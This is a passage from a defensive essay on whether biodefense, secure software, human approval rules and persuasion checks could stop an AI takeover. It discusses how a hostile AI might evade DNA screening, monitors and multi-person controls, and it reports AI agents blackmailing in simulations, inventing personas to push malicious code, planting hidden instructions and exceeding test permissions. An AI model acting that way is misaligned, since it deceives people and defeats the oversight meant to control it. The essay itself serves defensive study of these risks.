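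A mask gives 100-fold protection against mirror bacteria coming from soil and trees, compared with 10,000-fold when both the source and the person exposed are masked. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that 100-fold would be enough. If it weren't, people working outdoors would need an extra supply of filtered air. He estimates that American factories could make enough antibiotics for only about 10 percent of the population, even if they made nothing else, and people would have to keep taking the drugs indefinitely.

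Everyone would also need clean rooms to live in. One option is to fill rooms with glycol vapor, which fog machines produce. It kills airborne microbes and appears safe to breathe. In a closed room it can reduce them as much as 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects about 30-fold in an ordinary building, where the air keeps changing. Another option is to blow filtered air into a building so that air only leaks outward. Laboratories use this method to keep mice without working immune systems alive. Snyder-Beattie estimates that about 60 percent of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and that people could make the filters from household insulation. He says this works in theory but needs testing.

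Mirror bacteria might destroy crops too. Snyder-Beattie asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at the worst point of the year and that nothing would ever grow again. The United States would have about 18 months of food, including animal feed, and many European countries would have closer to six. Once its food ran out, the United States could feed its population on bacteria grown on natural gas, a product that fish farms already use as feed. This would take about 15 percent of the country's gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and some $500 billion of new factories. These estimates assume that the rest of the economy still works, but the people building the factories would be wearing masks and sleeping in sealed rooms.

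Most of the scientists who once hoped to build mirror bacteria now oppose it, and in 2026 an American and a Chinese arms-control organization jointly declared that nobody should ever create them. But an agreement among scientists doesn't bind an AI with its own laboratory. Moulange says that mirror bacteria are probably more than ten years away, but that some leading biologists worry AI could shorten that time.

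### Several attacks at once

Releasing a dozen pathogens together would strain medicine far more than it would strain masks or filters. A filter removes about the same fraction of each airborne pathogen however many there are, but vaccine makers would have to develop a dozen vaccines.

An attacker could also disrupt the supply of masks and vaccines. The Center for Health Security (2025) warns that in an emergency, countries all depend on the same few foreign supply chains for disposable masks. Elastomeric respirators reduce this dependence because their filters last about six months in use and the masks can be stored for up to 20 years. Storing them in homes and workplaces would be safest, since nobody would have to deliver them in an emergency. Vaccines are more vulnerable to disruption, as some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries.

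Snyder-Beattie says one of the plan's biggest weaknesses is that an AI might combine a pathogen with other weapons, such as cyberattacks or drones that hunt people. He says the plan would not withstand a simultaneous nuclear war. More people than planned might also have to leave home, for example to shut down data centers, so the country would need more masks.

He also assumes that people can stop the attacker after the first release. He finds this reasonable for a state or a terrorist group, because the whole world would turn against them. An AI hidden on many servers could keep attacking, and might have people make the next weapon while they believed they were making a cure. If people can't find and stop the AI, the first three pillars give them more time, but the AI can use that time too.

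### Screening DNA orders

Masks and filters protect people after a pathogen is released, while DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check each order and customer, is meant to prevent the release. Moulange sees screening as an obstacle even for a superintelligence, because it would still have to get its DNA from somewhere.

Screening rules were still patchy in 2026. Wiblin says that screening was required for federally funded research in the United States and was an option in the European Union's planned Biotech Act. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic then joined DNA suppliers and security experts in an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank where Moulange worked, found that mandatory screening would be worth its cost even if only the United Kingdom adopted it. But an AI could still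 order DNA from abroad.

A list-based screen is weaker than a filter because it can catch only dangers that somebody has already recognized. Wiblin reports a test in which standard screening missed altered versions of a known toxin. Developers have since updated their software. According to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates, the company Fourth Eon Bio is building tools to assess a sequence by its function instead of its resemblance to a listed one. Such a tool could catch unlisted threats, but a superintelligence might fool it because, unlike a filter, it has to distinguish dangerous sequences from safe ones.

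Screening can stop an attack before anyone is infected, and its records can help investigators find the buyer. But it does little against an AI that already works inside a drug company with approval to order anything. Moulange therefore wants strict limits on AI systems' unsupervised access to laboratories.

### Does biology favor the defender in the end?

Snyder-Beattie agrees that attackers have an enormous cost advantage in biology. After 2001 the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and he estimates that an attack could cost a thousandth of that or less. But he treats whether defenders can protect most people, if they are willing to pay, as a separate question. There he thinks biology differs from nuclear weapons, because pathogens are too small to get through walls and good filters, or to survive heat and ultraviolet light.

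He illustrates this with a thought experiment. If an attacker and a defender can each release any substance they like into a box with one person inside, the attacker probably wins. If ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first person, the defender may lose that person but can wall off the other nine.

Snyder-Beattie also suggests that medicine will eventually favor the defender, which he calls the "wrench hypothesis". Anything that copies itself has to take in material and process it with delicate machinery, so there should always be some molecule that jams this machinery without harming people, as antibiotics do in bacteria. An attacker can also find molecules that jam human machinery, but a poison doesn't copy itself, so the attacker has to deliver it to every victim.

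Part of this argument is that the defender moves second, against a pathogen that can't redesign itself, but the AI that designed it can make another. If the AI needs one month for a new pathogen and defenders need three to develop and produce a drug, they fall further behind with each new pathogen. Filters avoid this problem because a filter that stopped the first pathogen also stops the next. Snyder-Beattie himself describes such rapid drug design as science fiction for now.

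A long-run advantage also doesn't help if the attack comes before the defenses exist. Buterin relies on the second-strongest AI to install them in time, but Snyder-Beattie points out that a pathogen's design is mostly information, while masks and filters must be manufactured. A hostile AI might therefore have its weapons ready before a smarter, friendly one had produced enough masks. For this reason, he wants to make masks and filters now, when human-level technology is enough.

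### Extinction, collapse and surrender

How good the defenses have to be depends on what people want to prevent. To avoid extinction, enough people have to survive in enough places. Finland and Switzerland have shelters with protection against biological attack for most of their residents, who make up about 0.2 percent of the world's population. That is many times more people than the 800,000 survivors in the example from Vermeer's team. However, shelters protect people only while the food lasts, and they may not withstand drones.

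Preventing collapse takes much more, because power stations, waterworks, hospitals and food deliveries have to keep running. In the United States, that means protecting between 12 million and 45 million workers, according to the studies behind Snyder-Beattie's plan. Everyone else could stay at home until medical countermeasures arrived.

Surrender is harder to rule out, because it depends on what people expect to happen. In the United States, the 1 percent killed in Barten's example would be more than three million people. Essential services might survive that loss even if the government didn't. Masks that people already own would make the threat less frightening, and might discourage the AI from making it (deterrence by denial). A government can't be sure that untested defenses will work, but it would have more reason to give in if its citizens had none. At a little over $10 each, respirators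 for everyone on Earth would cost about $100 billion, roughly 0.1 percent of one year's global output.

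## Could software and infrastructure be made secure enough?

Defenses such as clean air and respirators depend on computers. Power companies use them to keep ventilation fans running, factories use them to make filters, and laboratories use them to spot new pathogens. An AI that could break into all these systems at once would weaken every other defense, so Buterin makes his case conditional on AI being unable to do this. He thinks developers will eventually write software secure enough to keep such an AI out.

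### Why software might favor the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a race between attackers and defenders to find software flaws. Once the defenders have repaired every flaw, even a much stronger attacker has none left to exploit. Real developers might manage this, because a program of finite length has a finite number of flaws and developers can start looking for them before release.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin expects an attacker who has the only superintelligent tool for finding software flaws to do well for a while. But if such tools are openly available, he expects developers to run them on every new version and fix the flaws before releasing it. He adds that sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it doesn't expose the whole computer, is getting better and more common.

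He expects flaws to survive where people's intentions are hard to state exactly. He also expects them in code that isn't critical to security, because companies will use cheaper programming to write more of it instead of making it safer. He thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. If a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for those systems, he argues, superintelligence would be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. He may be right, but in the scenario's ending where nearly everyone dies, all the superintelligences work against humans.

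Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives an economic version of the argument in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. Companies profit from new features, but a security flaw costs them nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then others often bear the cost. If AI makes programming almost free, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. To show what fixes alone can achieve, Barak cites TeX, a typesetting program that is now nearly free of errors because its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only made corrections since.

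Barak concludes that AI will probably end up helping defenders more than attackers, although attackers may adopt it sooner. His conclusion is about people who misuse AI. It doesn't carry over directly to a superintelligence because, as he notes, a much more intelligent opponent might have strategies the other side doesn't know exist.

Most software, unlike TeX, keeps changing. If programmers add *a* flaws a month, and developers' tools then remove a share *p* of all the flaws present, the number left settles at

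a × (1 − p) / p.

If 100 new flaws appear each month, the number left in the software levels off at about 100 if the tools remove half of all existing flaws each month, 11 if they remove 90 percent, and 1 if they remove 99 percent. But these figures cover only flaws the tools can recognize. If one new flaw in a hundred is one that only a superintelligence would notice, twelve of those accumulate every year.

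### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification mathematically proves that code meets its specification, an exact statement of what it should do, in every possible case and not just the cases somebody tested. It can rule out whole classes of flaw, such as code that writes outside the memory set aside for it. If the proof's assumptions hold, no attacker can exploit those flaws, however intelligent it is.

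The best-known verified systems are small. One is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart. In 2009, after several years of work, a team in Australia finished a proof that its code meets its specification. In a later US military research program, professional attackers who controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer couldn't get past seL4 to the flight controls. CompCert, another verified system, translates programs into machine instructions. When researchers at the University of Utah tested it alongside other translators, the only errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

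The Firefox browser has used some verified code for encryption since 2017. But nobody has verified anything close to the size of the Linux operating system. Its core, called the kernel, runs Android phones and much of the cloud, and the kernel alone has more than 40 million lines of code. Barak describes verifying such complex software as a "holy grail" that AI may help programmers approach in the longer term.

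### What a proof leaves out

A specification can be wrong. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns numbers in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the numbers the program was given. Wi-Fi had a similar problem. Researchers had proved that its procedure for setting up an encrypted connection was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef found a serious weakness in a step that their proof had left out, and manufacturers had to update their devices. Short specifications reduce this risk because more people can check them, which is one reason to verify a small component instead of a whole operating system.

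A proof about code also depends on the hardware working as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's data even if neither program contained a mistake. Buterin accepts this objection and wants manufacturers to build checks into the production of critical chips. He cites IRIS, a project that makes it easier to verify what is inside a chip. Even if such methods work, owners would have to replace their old hardware, which takes much longer than installing an update.

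The supply chain is another gap, because the program a customer installs may differ from the one somebody verified. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating a half-second delay found a backdoor that a trusted contributor had put in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Distributors withdrew the affected versions before most users had them. Independent groups can guard against such substitutions by building the same program separately and comparing the results, but they must also trust the tools they build it with.

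Old systems are harder to fix than new ones. A factory controller may stay in use for decades after its manufacturer stops issuing updates, and updates that are available often go uninstalled for a long time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026), OpenAI's researchers searched Linux for flaws in October 2026, and the company then advised treating anyone with enough resources and a limited account on an out-of-date machine as if they already controlled the machine.

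People can also configure sound software badly. In 2021 criminals got into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, through an old account that required only a password. They disrupted business computers, and the company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. Barak proposes giving every hospital and city hall AI agents that install updates, correct settings and watch for intruders day and night. However, attackers can trick those agents. If many organizations rely on the same AI, one weakness in it could expose them all, and a misaligned AI doing this work would already have access to the systems it was supposed to protect.

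### What AI found in heavily tested software

OpenAI's Linux search also tests the claim that flaws run out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of AI agents picked out the 7 percent of the kernel most relevant to security, a second group listed 2,308 possible flaws, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them. The agents showed that 948 distinct flaws would let someone with a limited account take full control of a computer. None of these would by itself let an outsider in over the internet. The run cost about $1.2 million.

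In July an older OpenAI model had found only 166 such flaws with the same research tool. Linux developers strengthened the code over the next three months, so the newer model evidently recognized many flaws that the older one had missed. Some of the difference came from higher spending. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* puts the July run at about $514,000, so OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much in October and found 5.7 times as many flaws.

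Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were unknown, so other people already knew about 360, or 38 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that such overlap helps the defender, but the defender would have found a smaller share of the flaws discovered by an attacker with a much better model.

Firefox is a similar case. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws in one version this spring with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, then hardened the browser further with several generations of AI. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* says Mozilla has already fixed more than 60 of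 the model's findings. The number of flaws may be finite, but each stronger model has so far found more, and nobody knows how many a superintelligence would find.

### Who got the tools first, and what they fixed

Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders early access to their strongest security models. Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners and added about 150 organizations in June, including energy, health care and communications providers. OpenAI's program is called Daybreak.

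Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after one month, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had repaired 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another Anthropic tool.

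By October the partners had reported 129,000 verified flaws, found between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives a total of more than 135,000 including Anthropic's own scanning, with over 9,300 patches released. These figures come from only 33 organizations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times as high.

Critics question what such totals mean. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 open-source findings by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. The maintainers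 of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six flaws, all of low severity.

The ledger probably understates the repairs, since Garrity himself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. The totals include different things, but most show far fewer flaws repaired than discovered.

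| Software searched | Flaws found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners' code and Anthropic's scans, to October | over 135,000 | over 9,300 patches |
| Open-source projects, Anthropic's ledger, early November | 37,966 | 217 |
| Open-source projects, Anthropic's count, late November | 5,087 | 629 |
| Linux kernel, ten days after the October search began | 948 | 61 |
| Firefox, found by GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | over 60 |

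Linux developers had made those 61 repairs on their own. OpenAI has since sent them hundreds of reports with suggested patches, after checks by its security researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, as writing on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". If that continues, the kernel would be moving toward the endgame Buterin describes. But most software doesn't have as many skilled developers as Linux and Firefox do.

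### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding flaws is only part of breaking into an organization. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed all 32.

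A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done.

Both networks were small, and AISI gave the models access to them at the start. Nobody was defending the networks, and AISI didn't penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

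Detection could make a large difference. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the model at each of the 32 steps, it would get through unnoticed 19 percent of the time. A model that finishes 60 percent of its attempts on the undefended network would then succeed about 12 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance of detection per step, it would succeed about 43 percent of the time. But an attacker that can start again elsewhere after each failure needs only one success, and most organizations don't have staff watching their networks at night.

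### Would an AI that could secure the internet be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that "dumb AIs" can repair only superficial problems and that an AI able to secure the whole internet would itself be dangerous. If they are right, securing the internet would require trusting an AI that could recognize, and therefore exploit, every opening a superintelligence could use. People who knew how to make such an AI trustworthy would already have solved much of the problem that made the defenses necessary.

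Some defensive tools are already dangerous if misused. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", the highest level on its scale of security risk, and offers it only to approved customers. A tool can also go beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. In a later OpenAI test, GPT-6 Cyber without special safety instructions left forbidden systems alone in 99.93 percent of cases, which means it failed to do so in about 7 of every 10,000. Clubic reports that OpenAI declined to explain what happened in those remaining cases.

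Splitting the work among many narrow tools might avoid the dilemma. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a system in which some agents look for flaws and others prepare patches, which engineers review before using them. Each agent can access only what its task requires. But every stage uses general models, so dividing the work restricts what the AI can access without making it less capable. If the model were misaligned, several copies of it could deliberately ignore the same flaw.

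Tools that really are narrow can do more than the word "superficial" suggests. In October 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model combined four flaws to get through several layers of protection in Chrome, according to Anthropic's account in Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*. Anthropic reported the flaws, and fixes were available before it published its results. Planning such a combination takes skill, but a defender can block it by repairing any one of the four flaws, without knowing how they fit together. Repairing flaws doesn't help if an attacker combines features that are harmless on their own, which nobody would think to repair.

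Formal verification offers a better way around the dilemma because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could write both the code and the proof, and a short, simple program could check every step and reject the proof if the AI had cheated. People would still have to write the specification or understand it well enough to notice a loophole, and they would need trustworthy hardware to run the checker. They can do this for a component like seL4, but nobody could write the specification for the whole internet, so Yudkowsky and Soares's objection still applies at that scale.

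### Securing vital systems or securing everything

To prevent the worst attacks, defenders need to secure only the systems whose compromise would threaten civilization, such as by causing a long failure of power or water or sending false orders to launch weapons. But there are many such systems. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities and 50,000 community water systems, many of them with no security staff. Securing the few hundred largest water systems first would help protect the supply of close to half the population.

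AI companies have begun to help secure infrastructure. Anthropic reserves its least restricted access for organizations that test power grids, flight systems and bank transfers, and vets them with the US government. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion program for defenders of infrastructure. But Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that many defenders feel the AI companies have given them more work than they can handle. A test at a mock power plant showed why defenders need help. An OpenAI model that started with almost no information found two unknown flaws in software for managing the plant's protective equipment.

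Weapons command is probably the most realistic case for thorough protection. One owner controls it, it needs few outside connections, and its essential functions change slowly. The US Air Force, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command system until 2019. Within several years, governments could plausibly use formal proofs to verify the most important components of weapons command and the safety controls of the largest power and water plants. That would be a strong defense against today's hackers and AIs. The proofs would still hold against a superintelligence, but it might get around them through the hardware or the staff.

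Securing every device before a fast takeoff isn't realistic, because owners would have to update or replace billions of them, including many that no company still supports. Even if every vital system were secured, an escaped AI would therefore still have plenty of ordinary computers to hide on or steal money from. Securing the vital systems would make it harder to cause a sudden blackout, but would do little to stop an AI from gaining power more quietly.

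Utilities can also limit the damage from flaws they haven't found. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. Manual controls work only if a utility keeps enough trained people, and many companies have cut such jobs to save money. Bringing those jobs back would cost more in wages, but utilities could do it without predicting which flaws a superintelligence might find.

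## Could an AI get around technical defenses by persuading people?

Most technical defenses depend on people who can bypass them. Administrators can change the settings on a secure server, engineers can carry files across an air gap, and a DNA company's staff can approve an order that the screening software stopped. A superintelligence might therefore try to persuade these people instead of attacking the machines.

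### Ways to win over an insider

An AI could argue to an insider that helping it bypass a technical defense is right, or pretend to be someone whose instructions the insider normally follows. It could offer money or threaten to reveal a secret. It could also recruit the insider to a cause, so that they keep helping without being asked again. A defense against one of these methods may not work against another.

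In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. But a callback doesn't protect against an AI that admits it is an AI and argues well.

Paying an insider leaves financial traces. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, paid cash for a $540,000 house while earning a government salary. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years out of conviction and took almost no money, so her bank account would have revealed little. A colleague reported his suspicions about her in 1996, but she talked her way through an interview and kept her job for another five years.

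Blackmail works on people who have something to hide from their employer, so an employer can weaken it by promising not to punish anyone who comes forward. In an Anthropic simulation mentioned in Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*, Claude and other models were sometimes willing to blackmail users to avoid deactivation. A milder kind of pressure has occurred outside simulations. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* recounts how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting software matplotlib, declined code from an AI agent in February 2026. The agent then published an attack on him. Shambaugh calls it self-evident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent wrote and uploaded the text by itself, though others suspected that a human had told it to.

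### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that people couldn't safely keep a superhuman AI locked in a computer. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper with the power to release it, and they typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The rules Yudkowsky later published ban real bribes and threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly. Both gatekeepers let him out, even though he had offered to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he failed.

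Yudkowsky then played three more games after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He says in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the next two and stopped. Other people have since tried the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is one player's account of losing.

Nobody can check how Yudkowsky won, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. He wanted secrecy so that readers couldn't insist they would have answered differently. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape, which made it easier to give in, but they also faced only a human opponent. The games are a good reply to the claim that no words could change a gatekeeper's mind, but they can't show how often a guard with real responsibilities would yield to a superintelligence. Each game also gave one person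 sole authority. Yudkowsky suggested, but didn't run, versions with a committee whose members could report what the AI had told them.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion in large experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

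The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AIs shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, shifted opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AIs. Among participants who had initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

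In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The people persuaded therefore only changed an opinion or gave up at most £1. An employee who helps an AI into a weapons laboratory risks prison, and may have trained for years to refuse such requests. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could detect no effect on donations after about four and a half months. This would hinder an AI that needs lasting supporters, but not one that needs someone's help only once, such as to open a door.

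The experiments also suggest a defense. The AIs wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AIs to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AIs made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. An organization could therefore limit the length of requests to its most important staff and require those staff to wait a day before acting on them. A superintelligence might still be more persuasive in fifty words than today's AIs are.

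All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI may not have the same advantage when it competes with someone the listener already knows and trusts. But an official may come to trust an AI that way after it has given them good advice for a year.

### An agent with invented colleagues

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to manipulate people who hadn't agreed to be in an experiment. AISI was testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks, and had deliberately given them internet access and turned off misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of these came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer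 into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

A bystander, a student in Texas named Sinan Can Demir, had helped by warning on the project's public page that the code was a trap. The agent denied this, then posed as a German engineer named Lena Brandt and said the code was clean. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess" his conclusion, as Carrier Management (2026) reports. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. He could test the code without relying on anyone's word, which is usually impossible for someone judging a political argument or a warning about a rival country.

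AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no real-world harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set, so the incident isn't evidence that it wanted power. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study for AISI, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it attacked were part of a simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Current models will therefore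 sometimes deceive people for an ordinary goal, even when nobody has told them to.

### Requiring several people to agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who want sensitive actions to need several approvals, also suggest dividing a secret such as a password among several people, so that none of them can give it away alone. Suppose five custodians must all agree before anyone can turn off a power plant's safety controls, and an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning over each one. If their decisions are independent, it wins over all five with probability

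0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

The result depends heavily on how many people have access and how many of them the AI needs.

| People the AI must win over | Chance that each yields | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 custodians | 30% | 0.24% |
| Any 5 of 8 custodians | 30% | 5.8% |
| Any 1 of 5 insiders | 5% | 23% |
| Any 1 of 100 insiders | 5% | 99.4% |
| Any 2 of 100 insiders | 5% | 96% |
| Any 10 of 100 insiders | 5% | 2.8% |

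If an organization appoints three spare custodians in case some are ill or die, the AI becomes about 24 times as likely to succeed. Requiring two people to approve does little good if any two of a hundred employees can give approval. Reducing the number of people with access helps more. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* recommends this for weapons and vital infrastructure, along with a longer chain of people an AI would have to convince.

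The same rule can also protect the AI. If all five custodians must agree to shut it down, it needs to win over only one of them, which it does 83 percent of the time. In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays in use because six of ten committee members vote for it. An organization can make this kind of persuasion harder by letting any one person stop the AI and requiring several to restart it, although an attacker could then stop it by winning over one person.

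### What reporting adds

People who refuse may also warn others. If half of them do, each approach stays secret with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. All five approaches then stay secret about 12 percent of the time, and in most of those cases the AI still hasn't persuaded everyone it needs.

Reporting makes an even larger difference among the hundred insiders. Suppose the AI approaches them one at a time, and a single report is enough for the organization to stop it. On each approach, the insider yields with probability 5 percent and reports it with probability 47.5 percent. The chance that somebody yields before anybody reports is

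0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) ≈ 9.5%,

instead of 99.4 percent. If only a tenth of those who refuse report it, the chance rises to about 34 percent.

These figures hold only if people recognize the approach as an attack and somebody acts on their report, which didn't happen quickly enough with Montes. They also depend on the AI picking its targets at random. If it could find the one insider with a 50 percent chance of yielding, its first attempt would be as likely to succeed as to fail.

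### One lie that moves everyone

Five custodians aren't independent if they read the same news and fear the same enemy. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI can create a crisis, or a convincing report of one, in which each custodian yields with probability 90 percent. Otherwise each yields about 23 percent of the time, so the average is still 30 percent. The chance that all five yield is now

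0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.233⁵ ≈ 6%,

about 25 times as high as before. Adding more custodians barely helps in the crisis. Ten of them would all yield about 3.5 percent of the time, whereas ten independent ones would do so about six times in a million.

Organizations can make custodians less alike by choosing them from different institutions, giving them separate sources of information and having them meet in person. This would expose many false reports, but it wouldn't help much in a real emergency, for instance if the AI had caused a blackout and offered the only quick way to end it.

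Barten, whose commentary recommended a longer human chain, considers resistance to persuasion the stronger part of RAND's proposal, but he isn't sure it can make an AI's chance of success vanishingly small. He also doubts that people could put layers of human guards around all the equipment an AI might turn into a weapon, from nuclear plants to self-driving cars.

### A personal AI that checks messages

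Many people whom an AI might want to influence don't guard anything, and voters and ministers can't refer every decision to a committee. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. It would warn its owner about manipulation and be almost as capable as a superintelligent persuader. He cites an early example, Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone. He also wants people to get their information from more varied sources, so that no AI can control all of it.

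Such a checker could catch false claims that people miss. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell whether their partner was making things up. However, true claims were about as persuasive as false ones, so an AI could mislead people with carefully selected facts that a checker would confirm. Labeling messages as AI-written may not help, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

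An attacker could also target the checker. During AISI's July tests, the agent tried to manipulate the maintainer's AI coding assistant by hiding instructions in a message to him. Using checkers from several developers would make it harder for one such trick to work on everyone, unless the checkers sided with the attacker.

Owners may also ignore a checker that works well. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a serious attempt at manipulation, and the checker flags 99 percent of those and 1 percent of honest messages. Only about one warning in a hundred would be correct, and most people would soon stop reading them. Someone in charge of dangerous equipment could still justify investigating every warning, because a wrong decision would do far more harm than the lost time.

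Buterin accepts that it would be very hard to get everyone to use such tools quickly. He suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers in important companies, many of whom already consult several AIs before making decisions. The tools might protect them from lies and threats, but the officials in AI 2027 hand power to Agent-5 mainly because its advice is good. To prevent that, the tools would have to convince officials to turn down help that was making them more successful.

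## Can control of computing power starve a rogue AI?

An AI needs chips to run, whether it is persuading an official, designing a pathogen or searching software for flaws. People who controlled the chips could therefore obstruct many routes to takeover at once.

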